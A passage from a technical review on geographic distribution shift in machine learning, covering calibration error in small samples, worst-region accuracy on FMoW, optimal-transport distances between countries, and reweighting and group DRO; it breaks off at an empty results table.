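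A wrong calibration intercept often means that the outcome is rarer or more common in the new place, while a low slope suggests that the patterns the model learned elsewhere are weaker there. Neither measure will reveal errors that cancel out across groups.

### Why small samples look badly calibrated

Suppose that a model gives five cases a 50% chance each, and that 50% is exactly right. The observed frequency cannot be 50%, because half of five is not a whole number. It will be 40% or 60% with probability 20/32, 20% or 80% with probability 10/32, and 0% or 100% with probability 2/32. The expected gap between forecast and frequency is

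(20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5) / 32 = 0.19

With 50 cases the expected gap is about 0.06, and with 500 it is about 0.02. In general it is about 0.4/√n.

The ECE adds up such gaps without regard to sign, so they do not cancel across bins. Take a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions fall equally into ten bins, at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Its ECE will average about 0.01 in a city with 10,000 test cases and about 0.10 in a town with 100. Ranking the two places by ECE would make the model look ten times worse in the town, when the only difference is the number of cases. A high ECE in a data-poor place may therefore be noise.

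A simulation can show how much of an ECE is due to noise. For each test case, the analyst draws an artificial outcome using the model's predicted probability, then calculates the ECE of the whole set. Repeating this a thousand times shows which values would be normal if the model were calibrated. If the real ECE is well above them, the model is probably miscalibrated. To compare a town with a city, the analyst can draw many samples of 100 cases from the city and see how often their ECE is at least as high as the town's.

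A small sample can also hide real miscalibration, so a normal ECE does not prove that the model is calibrated. The intercept works better with few cases because it is a single number estimated from all of them, but in the town with 100 cases its 95% interval would still be about ±0.48. Events forecast at 50% could then have a true frequency as low as 38% or as high as 62% without the test detecting the error.

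### Regional accuracy on satellite images

FMoW was one of the first widely used benchmarks to make the worst region's score its main result. A model must assign each satellite image to one of 62 types of land or building use. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the 22,108 test images from 2016 to 2018. Both sets cover the whole world, so the benchmark tests how well a pooled model performs in later years on regions included in its training data.

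In the original experiments, Koh and colleagues found a worst-region accuracy of 32.3% for ordinary training (ERM). Adding images from the test period to the training mix raised it to 48.6%. The 16.3-point gap reflects the passage of time as well as geography, and it does not show how accurate the model would be in a region left out of training.

*Accuracy on the Line* reports that models generally perform worst in Africa, although Oceania has fewer training images, so the number of local examples does not explain the ranking by itself. African images may be harder to classify or have changed more between the two periods.

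WILDS 2.0, an update of the benchmark, kept the same labelled images and measures, so later scores can be compared with the original ones. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues repeated ordinary training with a standard image network and compared it with their LADDER method, which gives more weight to the training years most like the test images. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports results for CLIP, a larger model first trained on captioned pictures. The paper's new fine-tuning method, SAE-FT, limits how much training on FMoW can change the features CLIP already has.

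| Model | Worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original result | 32.3% |
| Ordinary training, 2026 | 30.7% |
| LADDER, 2026 | 31.5% |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 40.2% |
| CLIP, SAE-FT, 2026 | 42.8% |

LADDER raised accuracy on all test images from 46.7% to 50.2%, but accuracy in the worst region rose by only 0.8 points. The worst-region score had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over five runs of ordinary training, so this gain could be chance. CLIP did much better in the worst region, where one version reached 42.8%, but this was still far below that version's 69.2% accuracy on new images from the training period worldwide. A simpler penalty on changes to the features did equally well on both measures, so the gain over ordinary fine-tuning does not depend on the details of the new method.

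### Calibration on degraded images

Research on geospatial models rarely covers calibration. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, checked 152 papers that present these models and found that none reported an ECE, a Brier score or a reliability diagram. They then tested calibration on 16 encoders, the parts of a model that turn an image into features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on everyday photographs. The other was a simple baseline with random features. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a final layer on each of four classification datasets.

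On clean images the two main groups were almost equal. The satellite encoders had an average accuracy of 84.7% and an ECE of 0.034, against 83.9% and 0.038 for the general ones. Lehmann and colleagues then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, each at five levels of severity. The satellite encoders had the larger average ECE in all 15 settings. At the middle level of severity, the figures were:

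| Corruption | Satellite encoders, ECE | General encoders, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Sensor noise | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Motion blur | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Nearly all the encoders became overconfident, the satellite encoders more than the others. Under moderate cloud, average accuracy across all 16 fell from 84% to 34%, while confidence fell much less. As the corruption grew worse, setting aside the 10% of images on which a model was least confident also stopped helping, because the models were highly confident in many of their errors.

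None of these tests concerns geography. The corrupted images show the same places as the clean ones, so the results are relevant to cloudy regions or poor sensors, but not to unfamiliar buildings or crops. The 15 settings all use the same encoders, so they are not independent confirmations. The satellite and general encoders also differ in architecture, size and training method, as well as in their training images. Panopticon, the best satellite encoder under cloud, did about as well as the average general encoder.

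In a test closer to the problem of data-poor places, Lehmann and colleagues trained the final layer on between 1% and 75% of the available examples and found that calibration was worst with the fewest. The ranking of encoders by accuracy was fairly similar at 1% and 75%, with a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation for calibration was only 0.28. Someone with few local labels therefore cannot rely on a published calibration ranking from a large dataset. The small samples came from the same datasets as the large ones, so the test shows the effect of scarcity but not of a change of place.

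### A maternal-risk model in three Nigerian hospitals

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study from the Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies that measured a medical model's calibration after a real change of place. The researchers trained the model on Asian benchmark data to identify high-risk pregnancies from age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose, body temperature and three measures derived from these. They then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria.

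| Measure | Benchmark data | Nigerian records |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.964 (0.955–0.972) | 0.865 (0.822–0.905) |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| ECE | 0.045 | 0.234 |

Sensitivity is the share of high-risk women whom the model identifies, and specificity is the share of other women whom it correctly leaves out. The model still ranked women fairly well in Nigeria, but its probabilities were far off, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.234. Sampling noise cannot explain an error that large. A calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.08 on 382 cases, even with 15 equal bins and every prediction near 50%, where noise is greatest. The ECE does not show whether the probabilities were too high or too low, so a hospital would also need the calibration intercept before it could correct them.

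The AUC and the sensitivity may overstate how well the model would perform in practice, because both allow for a different decision threshold in each place. Koh and colleagues also note this problem when they advise against comparing groups by AUC. A hospital that kept the threshold from the benchmark data could get quite different results.

Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUC was only 0.581, and the model wrongly flagged 66.7% of those who were not at high risk. Yesil describes this as misclassifying two-thirds of diabetic pregnant women, but the 66.7% excludes women who were at high risk, and women in the top third don't necessarily have diabetes. The group has only about 127 women, and the interval for the AUC, 0.430 to 0.732, ranges from worse than chance to moderately good. These results are a reason to collect more records from such women before using the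 model on them.

The change of country does not fully explain the lower scores. In Nigeria, models trained on benchmark data from Kaggle and the UCI repository had an AUC of 0.920, while those trained on benchmark data from Mendeley had 0.816. That difference is as large as the drop from the benchmark score to the Nigerian score. The researchers also had to remove 1,987 duplicate records from their data. If copies of a record are in both the training and test sets, a random split will greatly overstate how well a model works on new patients.

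### Population grids and disputed reference data

Testing a model place by place also requires trustworthy local figures to compare with. Population grids divide census counts among small squares of land, often with the help of satellite images, and aid agencies use them to plan vaccinations and disaster relief. These grids differ from the models above, and some learn little or nothing from labelled examples, but the question of whether a global product serves rural places as well as cities applies to them too.

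*Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) compares five population grids with an independent source, dam builders' reports of how many people they resettled from land that was to be flooded. Across 307 dam projects in 35 countries, all five grids underestimated the population of the flooded land, by 53% for WorldPop, 65% for GWP, 67% for GRUMP, 68% for LandScan and 84% for GHS-POP. The paper concludes that even the most accurate grid underestimates the rural population by half.

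In *Billions uncounted*, Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion. In the sample for the year 2000, 203 of the 307 areas were in China. Without China, the bias of GRUMP shrank from −66.9% to −12.2%, while that of WorldPop grew from −53.4% to −71.2%. The overall result held, but the ranking of the grids changed. Koebe and colleagues also object to the use of grids from about ten years before a dam's completion. At one German reservoir, people had sold their homes long before then, so a grid that correctly showed an empty valley could still appear to have missed the people who once lived there.

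Percentages also exaggerate errors in tiny places. About 13 people lived on the site of another German reservoir, so an estimate of 7 would be 46% too low, but by only six people. River valleys chosen for dams may also not resemble other rural land.

The main disagreement is over whether the grids leave people out or put them in the wrong place. If a satellite map misses a hamlet, the grid will usually assign its inhabitants to the nearest larger settlement, which leaves the district total unchanged. There is good evidence that this happens. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017) reports that in one rural test area the GHSL settlement map detected only 4% of what it should have, against 84% for a newer map. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) found that GHS-POP puts too many people in city centres and too few in outlying areas.

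WorldPop, which produces one of the five grids, makes a similar case in *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*. Its researchers and others found that the differences between the grids largely disappear when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the grids could agree and all be too low, especially if they rely on the same census. The wider area also contains more people, so any local error is a smaller percentage of the total. Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study* now carries a note in which the original researchers accept that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted.

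The dam study is therefore good evidence that grids can be badly wrong about small rural areas, particularly in older data, but poor evidence that half of the world's rural population is missing from them. The local errors matter to an agency choosing a site for a village clinic, but much less to one estimating the population of a province. A test of any global model should likewise use areas of the size that people will make decisions about.

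## Predicting where a model will transfer before labels exist

Testing a model in a place requires local labels, which many data-poor places lack. But coordinates and satellite images are available for these places, and several methods use such information to measure how far a new place is from the training data. These methods assume that a model does worse in places unlike those it was trained on.

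### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a method for maps made with machine learning. It marks out an area of applicability, where the inputs are similar enough to the training inputs for the model's cross-validation error to hold on average. Cross-validation splits the training data into parts, called folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. The method has six steps:

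1. Rescale each input to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data.
2. Multiply each input by its importance in the model, so that inputs the model barely uses count for little.
3. Find the distance from the new place to the nearest training example.
4. Divide this by the average distance between pairs of training examples. The result is the dissimilarity index.
5. Calculate the index for each training example too, using its nearest neighbour in a different fold.
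6. Flag the new place if its index is higher than 95% of those for the training examples.

Suppose a model uses rainfall, with importance 3, and elevation, with importance 1. If a village differs from the nearest training site by one standard deviation in rainfall and two in elevation, the distance is √(3² × 1² + 1² × 2²), or about 3.6. If the average distance between training sites is 4, dividing by it gives a dissimilarity index of 0.9. In one of Meyer and Pebesma's examples the threshold was 0.59, which would put this village outside the model's area of applicability.

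A later study of forests in the Carpathian Mountains, *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026), instead sets the threshold at the third quartile of the training indices plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for the method, adds a count of the training examples within the threshold distance. The count distinguishes a place with one similar training example from a place with fifty.

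Meyer and Pebesma used 972 simulations to choose the 95% threshold. In these, random forests (averages of many decision trees) learned to predict an artificial outcome across Europe from climate data. In one simulation with 50 training sites and an outcome between 0 and 1, the root mean squared error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The cross-validation error was 0.08, close to the error inside the area but far below the error outside it. The dissimilarity index also correlated with the true errors (r = 0.71), whereas disagreement among the trees had a quite different pattern on the map.

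The area of applicability depends on the type of cross-validation. Meyer and Pebesma also simulated 500 training sites in 50 tight clusters, much as real labels cluster around cities. Random folds gave an error of 0.021 and a small area, while folds that kept each cluster together gave an error of 0.039 and a much larger area. Each figure was close to the true error within its own area, so the lower error applies only to the smaller area.

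These simulations favour the method, because the outcome depended on the climate inputs in the same way everywhere. Real places can differ in ways that the inputs do not record. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, warn that the relationship between inputs and outcome may differ in a new region even if the inputs look familiar. In their simulations of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, every kind of cross-validation they tried was too optimistic when the model predicted a separate region. Counting only predictions inside the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to the model's true performance.

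Results on real data are less consistent. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, predicted tree canopy height from AlphaEarth's numerical descriptions of each location. For a model trained on Europe and applied to the other continents, the rank correlation between distance and error was 0.44. For a model trained on the other continents and applied to Europe, it was −0.04, so the distance did not help to find the errors. This second model explained about twice as much of the variation in canopy height in Europe as the European model did elsewhere, so there was less failure to predict.

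Benson and colleagues also tried a sparse version of the descriptions, in which only about 16 of 1,024 numbers are active for a typical location. Distances between the sparse descriptions ranked the errors better in 77 of 88 tests for canopy height, but in only 41 of 88 for ground elevation. A random sparse code did just as well for canopy height, so the gain did not come from anything the sparse version had learned. They advise checking a distance against held-out errors for each new outcome before trusting it. A developer with labels from several regions can do this by leaving out one region at a time and checking whether the most distant places have the largest errors.

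### Optimal transport

The area of applicability is assessed separately for each place. Someone deciding whether to use a model from one country in another may instead want a single distance between the two datasets, which optimal transport provides. It treats the source data as piles of earth and the target data as holes of the same total volume, and finds the way to fill the holes that takes the least work. The work needed to move earth from a pile to a hole depends on how different the source example is from the target example.

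For n source examples and m target examples, the distance is

OT = min Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ c(i, j)

where c(i, j) is the cost of matching source example i with target example j, and πᵢⱼ is the amount moved between them. Each source example must send out 1/n in total, and each target example must receive 1/m.

Suppose buildings cover 20% and 90% of the land in two source images, and 30% and 50% in two target images. Matching 20% with 30% and 90% with 50% gives an average difference of 25 percentage points. The opposite matching gives 45 points, so the distance is the smaller average, 25 points.

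The distance can be large even when the source has plenty of suitable training data. For example, if the source contains equal numbers of cities and villages and the target contains only villages, optimal transport must turn the cities into villages, so the distance may be large. The dissimilarity index would be low in this case because it uses only the nearest training example.

### GeoSpOT

*OT on the Map* introduces GeoSpOT, a version of optimal transport for geographic data. It converts each image or text into a list of numbers with a standard pretrained network. It converts the coordinates into a second list with a location encoder, a network trained to match coordinates with images of the place. Two such encoders are GeoCLIP, trained on geotagged Flickr photographs, and SatCLIP, trained on satellite images. Two distant places can therefore have similar location lists if they tend to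 look alike.

The cost of matching two examples is, in its simplest form,

c = λ × (distance between features) + (1 − λ) × (distance between locations)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Optimal transport with this cost gives the distance between two countries. The researchers used a faster approximation, which they corrected so that the distance from a dataset to itself is zero. If λ is 0, the calculation needs only coordinates, so it works before anyone has collected an image.

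To test the distance, the researchers trained a separate model on each country. They then compared a source country's model with the target country's own model, both on test data from the target:

relative loss = (accuracy of source model − accuracy of target model) / accuracy of target model

If the source model is right 40% of the time and the target's own model 50%, the relative loss is −20%.

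The images came from three collections, including FMoW and Geo-YFCC. FMoW, the satellite land-use dataset, supplied images from 25 countries or regions. Geo-YFCC, introduced in *Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization* (2021), contains about 1.1 million Flickr images from 62 countries in 1,261 categories. Its labels come from keywords in users' tags, and *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (2022) reports that many of them are wrong.

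The third collection, GeoDE, is smaller and more carefully made. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of everyday object, such as stoves and front doors. The 61,940 photographs are spread roughly evenly across the objects and six world regions. CLIP, the model trained on captioned pictures, recognised 85.8% of the objects in Europe and 78.7% in Africa. The GeoSpOT test used the 19 countries with at least 1,000 photographs.

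The table shows the strength of the rank correlation between distance and loss of accuracy. In every case, larger distances went with larger losses.

| Distance based on | Geo-YFCC images | FMoW | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| GeoCLIP locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Image features and GeoCLIP | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| SatCLIP locations | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
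| Plain geographic distance | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

GeoCLIP's coordinates alone did about as well as the images on two datasets and better on FMoW. Plain geographic distance was the weakest measure on all three.

The high figure for Geo-YFCC may partly reflect the dataset. GeoCLIP was trained on Flickr images, which are also the source of Geo-YFCC. The dataset's label frequencies also vary greatly between countries. "Temple", for example, is the most common label in Cambodia but rare in the United States. A distance that captures such differences could predict losses due to label shift. GeoDE has little label shift because its objects are evenly spread.

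The number of regions also matters. An earlier test in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Performance Under Geographic Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Klemmer and colleagues, 2025) compared the five continents in FMoW. The correlations with image and location features had p-values between 0.14 and 0.27, so they could easily have been due to chance.

### What a correlation of 0.33 is worth

On GeoDE, the GeoCLIP distance explained 8% of the variation in accuracy loss, so it barely helps to forecast how much accuracy a model will lose in a particular country. If losses vary between pairs of countries with a standard deviation of 10 points, a prediction from the distance would still typically be off by about 9.6 points, since √(1 − 0.08) is about 0.96.

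The distance is a little more useful for ranking. The following figures assume that distance and loss have a joint normal distribution:

| Rank correlation | Chance of picking the safer of two transfers | Share of the worst fifth of transfers found among the most distant fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.33 | 61% | 35% |
| 0.70 | 75% | 58% |

With a correlation of 0.33, rejecting the most distant fifth of transfers would still let through about two-thirds of the worst ones. That is too many for deciding whether to deploy a model, but the ranking could help decide where to collect the first labels. Even with a correlation of 0.70, the same rule would let through about four in ten of the worst transfers.

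The test also differs from the decision in several ways. Each model was trained on one country, whereas a global model is trained on many. The correlations pool all pairs of countries, so they do not show how well the distance ranks possible targets for a single model. The relative loss does not measure how hard the local task is. On the Arizona wheat images, even a model trained on similar images did badly, so a small relative loss there would not make a model useful.

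The correlations may also not hold for data-poor places, because the countries in the test were comparatively rich in data. Geo-YFCC, for example, includes only countries with at least 10,000 images.

### Choosing countries to train on

A distance can also help to choose training data for a target without labels. *OT on the Map* tested a procedure on Geo-YFCC that starts with the country closest to the target, then repeatedly adds whichever country brings the combined data closest to the target. The experiments used one, two or five countries chosen this way, with equal numbers of images from each, up to a total of 2,000. The targets were China, Brazil and the United States.

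The selected source countries always gave better results than countries picked at random. Adding more of them helped for China, made little difference for Brazil and reduced accuracy for the United States. When a single source country was selected for the United States, it was Canada under every version of the distance. For Brazil, the GeoCLIP version led to the selection of some neighbours, such as Argentina and Colombia, but also France and Portugal.

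Only some choices of countries beat a sample drawn from all the other countries. For China, the best choice of two or five countries beat it, but the best single country did not. The best version of the distance varied with the target and the number of countries, and the best value of the weight λ differed between datasets. Without target labels, a developer would not know which version or value to use, or how many countries to choose.

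The small budget also limits what the experiment can show. A sample of 2,000 images from all the other countries averages only about 33 per country and fewer than two for each of the 1,261 categories. With 5,000 or 10,000 images, training on a suitable number of chosen countries worked as well as or better than training on the sample from all countries. These results do not show that a developer with a million labelled images should discard most of them. The developer could instead keep them all and give more weight to those from similar cities.

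### Shifts in human mobility

In *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of difference between regions. They studied models that estimate how many people commute between each pair of neighbourhoods in a county from the neighbourhoods' demographics and local amenities. They trained each type of model separately on each of 48 US states and tested it on counties in the other states, 2,265 counties in all.

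The mutual information shift measures how much a neighbourhood's inputs reveal about whether it belongs to the source or the target. It is zero if every input has the same distribution in both. The Moran shift is the target's Moran's I, a standard measure of how strongly neighbouring areas resemble each other, minus the source's. Suppose two counties have equal numbers of rich and poor neighbourhoods, but one is divided into a rich half and a poor half while the other is mixed like a chessboard. Incomes have the same distribution in both counties, so only the Moran shift would detect the difference.

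For all four types of model, predictions were worse when the mutual information shift was larger, and better when the inputs were more clustered in the target than in the source. In the regression for DeepGravity, the most accurate type, each additional unit of mutual information shift went with a fall of only about half a percentage point in the overlap between predicted and real flows. That overlap averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. For the other types, the fall per unit was 9 to 19 times as large.

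Transfer was also asymmetric. A model from one state could do well in a second state while the second state's model did badly in the first, with differences in overlap of up to 0.2. An optimal transport distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this asymmetry. Models trained on California, Florida or New Jersey generally transferred worse than models from elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of training data and average transfer, although they could easily have missed a modest link with only 48 states.

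The choice of score changed which places looked difficult. Overlap was highest in the Midwest and lowest along the coasts, but errors in the number of commuters were generally larger in the Midwest than in the East. So a distance that predicts one kind of failure may not predict another.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

All these methods compare inputs or locations, so they mainly detect covariate shift. They can detect label shift only if it changes the inputs, and they cannot directly detect concept shift. In the earlier two-slope example, if the input has the same distribution in the city and in rural areas, any distance computed from the input will be zero with enough data, even though the pooled model does far worse in rural areas.

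A large distance may still warn indirectly of concept shift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Benson and colleagues point out that a type of land missing from the training data often brings such a change too. Location encoders might pick up similar clues, since inputs may relate to outcomes differently in places that look different. Only local labels can confirm concept shift, and a small distance does not rule it out.

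None of these distances measures calibration either. The studies compared them with accuracy, the size of errors or the overlap of commuter flows, but not with calibration error. A distance also doesn't indicate whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low. For example, a model might predict that 30% of cases will be positive when the true figure is 15% in one town and 45% in another. Both towns could be equally far from the training data, but the model's probabilities would need lowering in the first and raising in the second.

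## Changing the training through weights, worst-region objectives and location inputs

A developer with labels from many regions can retrain the global model so that data-rich regions dominate it less. Giving data-poor regions more weight, or training to improve the region where the model performs worst, changes the compromise between places. Adding location as an input can make a compromise unnecessary, because it lets the model treat places differently.

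### Balanced sampling and importance weights

Balanced sampling draws training examples from each region equally often, however many the region supplied. Importance weighting keeps the original sample and multiplies each example's loss by a weight. If the target's inputs have a different distribution from the training inputs, the right weight is the density ratio

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

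where p_target(x) and p_source(x) measure how common the input x is in the target and in the training data. Suppose that mud-brick houses appear in 2% of the training images and 20% of the target images, and that the images do not otherwise differ. Each training image with such a house gets a weight of 10, and every other image gets 80/98, or about 0.82.

Under covariate shift, the weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of a model's loss in the target. This is not generally true under concept shift, because a weight changes how much an example counts but not its outcome. Weights also cannot make up for inputs that the training data lack entirely.

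Large weights also make the result depend on few examples. The effective sample size measures this loss of information:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 10 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 39. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) reports that FMoW, a satellite land-use dataset, has 34,816 training images from Europe but 1,582 from Africa and 1,641 from Oceania. To give the five regions equal total weight, each African image would need 22 times the weight of a European one. This would reduce the effective sample size from about 76,800 to about 18,200.

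Giving urban and rural areas equal weight can shift a model towards cities. This would happen with PovertyMap, a dataset for predicting wealth from satellite images, because 66% of its training images are rural.

### Minimising the largest regional loss

Balanced weights depend on how many examples a region has, not on how badly the model does there. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead looks for the parameters θ that make the largest regional loss as small as possible:

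minimise over θ: max(L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₖ(θ))

This also limits the loss on any mixture of the training regions, since a mixture's loss is an average of the regions' losses. It provides no guarantee for a region outside the training data.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a training procedure that works for large neural networks. It keeps a weight for each region and repeats four steps:

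1. Draw examples from one region and calculate the model's loss on them.
2. Multiply that region's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on these examples, with a step proportional to the region's weight.

Suppose the loss is 0.5 in the city and 1.5 in rural areas, η is 0.1, and both weights start at 0.5. After one update for each region, the weights are 0.475 for the city and 0.525 for rural areas. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would reach 0.27 and 0.73.

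Group DRO gives more weight to a region with a high loss, even if the loss is high because the labels are noisy. In the earlier two-slope example, it gives the same slope as equal weights, 1.25, when both places have a noise variance of 1. If the rural noise variance rises to 2, the slope falls to about 0.92 and the city's excess error rises from 0.56 to 1.17. Above a rural noise variance of 3.25, group DRO fits only the rural data. A developer should therefore check the quality of the labels in the worst region before training to reduce its loss.

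### Networks that fit every training example

Weights matter only if the model lacks the capacity to fit every region well at once. A large network can often fit every training example, and then the training loss is close to zero in every region, whatever the weights. The model may still fail on new cases from a data-poor region, but the training losses no longer show this.

Weights lose much of their effect even before the loss reaches zero. In a classifier with two classes, an example's margin m is the amount by which its score favours the correct class. For large margins the usual loss is about e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

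w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to subtracting about 5.5 from the margin. This shift matters a lot early in training but little once the margins are many times larger.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this pattern across several tasks and types of network. They tried weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and with most of these the model ended up indistinguishable from one trained without weights. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. Dropout switches off parts of the network at random during training.

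*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal explanation for models that can separate the training classes. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training, as in group DRO. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a replication on artificial data and small photographs, reaches the same conclusion as Byrd and Lipton.

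Sagawa and colleagues showed how much regularisation can matter. In one experiment, a network had to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. The table gives the test accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and sex.

| Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
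| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, both models classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs correctly in every group, so group DRO had almost no training error left to reduce. A regularisation penalty a thousand times the usual size prevented such a close fit, so improving accuracy in one group could lower it in another. Training accuracy in the worst group then fell to 40.4% with ERM but stayed at 93.4% with group DRO. Early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted all the training data, had a similar effect. With the larger penalty, average test accuracy was 93.5% for group DRO and 95.8% for ERM.

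The right kind of regularisation depends on the network. A stronger L2 penalty did not help a language model that judged whether two sentences agree, but group DRO with early stopping raised the model's worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%.

Small groups may need a further adjustment because the gap between training and test accuracy is usually larger for them. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. On a set of bird photographs whose smallest group had 56 images, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

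They also compared group DRO with balanced sampling after tuning both. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 47.8% with ERM, 83.3% with balanced sampling and 88.9% with group DRO. On the sentence pairs, however, balanced sampling did slightly worse than ERM, so a developer who tries it as an easy first step needs to test it.

Group DRO has an advantage in these experiments because the researchers knew which misleading clue the model would use and defined the groups by it. A continent is a much cruder group, and the geographic results are weaker. *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a worst-region accuracy on FMoW of 31.2% for group DRO and 34.9% for ERM. The paper also tests temperature forecasts for US states left out of training. Group DRO had a slightly lower error than ERM when the models learned from northern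 states and predicted southern ones, but a higher error when they learned from eastern states and predicted western ones.

### Letting the prediction depend on place

If the same input implies different outcomes in different places, a model needs some way to tell the places apart. Monteiro, Gibert and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Conditional Predictors for Domain Adaptation*, trained two networks together. One learns to predict which domain an input comes from, and passes a list of numbers z from an inner layer to the main network. The main network uses z to rescale and shift its own features:

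adjusted feature = γ(z) × feature + β(z)

In the two-slope example, γ could be 2 in the city and 0.5 in rural areas, which would remove both errors. The model infers z from the input, so it needs no domain label when it makes predictions. This cannot work if the inputs do not reveal the place.

Monteiro and colleagues tested the method on pictures in different styles, not from different places. When they left clip art out of training, accuracy on it was 58.4%, against 52.5% for an ordinary network and 54.7% for a deeper one. These figures come from the stage of training with the best test accuracy, but choosing the stage without test data lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Removing the requirement to predict the domain barely changed accuracy, so the gain may come mostly from the more flexible network.

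D3G, the method that Yao and colleagues propose, uses separate final layers, or heads. All regions share the layers that turn an image into features, but each training region has its own head. For a case from region t, the prediction is a weighted average of the heads' predictions:

prediction = Σᵣ aᵣₜ fᵣ(x) / Σᵣ aᵣₜ

where fᵣ(x) is the prediction of region r's head and aᵣₜ is the similarity between regions r and t. If one head predicts 80% and has a similarity of 0.9, and another predicts 30% and has a similarity of 0.1, the result is 75%.

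A head for a data-poor region has few examples of its own, so D3G adds a second loss that trains the weighted average of the other heads to predict each training example correctly. An example from one country therefore also trains the heads of similar countries.

The similarities combine geographic closeness with a part that the model learns. Closeness alone can be misleading. Turkey borders Syria, but Yao and colleagues point to European influence on Turkish architecture, and the learned part reduced the similarity between the two countries. On images from Asian countries, the learned part alone gave a worst-country accuracy of only 21.2%, compared with 26.9% for a plain average of the heads and 28.1% for the learned part and closeness combined.

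On the full FMoW dataset, D3G raised worst-region accuracy from 34.9% to 39.5%, well beyond the variation of about half a point between runs. For the Asian countries, its gain over ERM was 2.1 points, smaller than the 3.8-point variation in ERM's results. A simpler method, which trained the ERM model further with more weight on similar regions, reached 36.4% on FMoW, a gain about a third as large as D3G's.

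### Replacing region labels with coordinates

Continent labels treat Morocco and South Africa as the same place, and Morocco and Spain as unrelated. Crasto (2025), in *Robustness to Geographic Distribution Shift Using Location Encoders*, replaced them with a continuous representation of each image's coordinates. The simplest encoder, called WRAP, turns longitude φ and latitude θ into four numbers:

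[sin φ, cos φ, sin θ, cos θ]

Places at 179° east and 179° west get almost the same numbers, as they should, although their longitudes look far apart.

Crasto added the encoder to both of the methods above. In the domain conditional predictor (DCP), a small network uses the coordinates instead of the image to produce z. In D3G, the coordinates determine how much each head counts. The developer needs region labels for training, but only coordinates afterwards.

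Crasto also tested two methods that try to remove differences between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that let the same simple classifier work best in every domain, and CORAL makes the features' means and covariances similar across domains. For both, Crasto replaced the region labels with clusters of places that have similar embeddings from SatCLIP, the location encoder trained on satellite images.

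The experiments used a large version of CLIP for FMoW and a much smaller network for PovertyMap. PovertyMap scores are correlations (r) between predicted and actual wealth, and its two groups are urban and rural areas. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Method | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region | PovertyMap, average | PovertyMap, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
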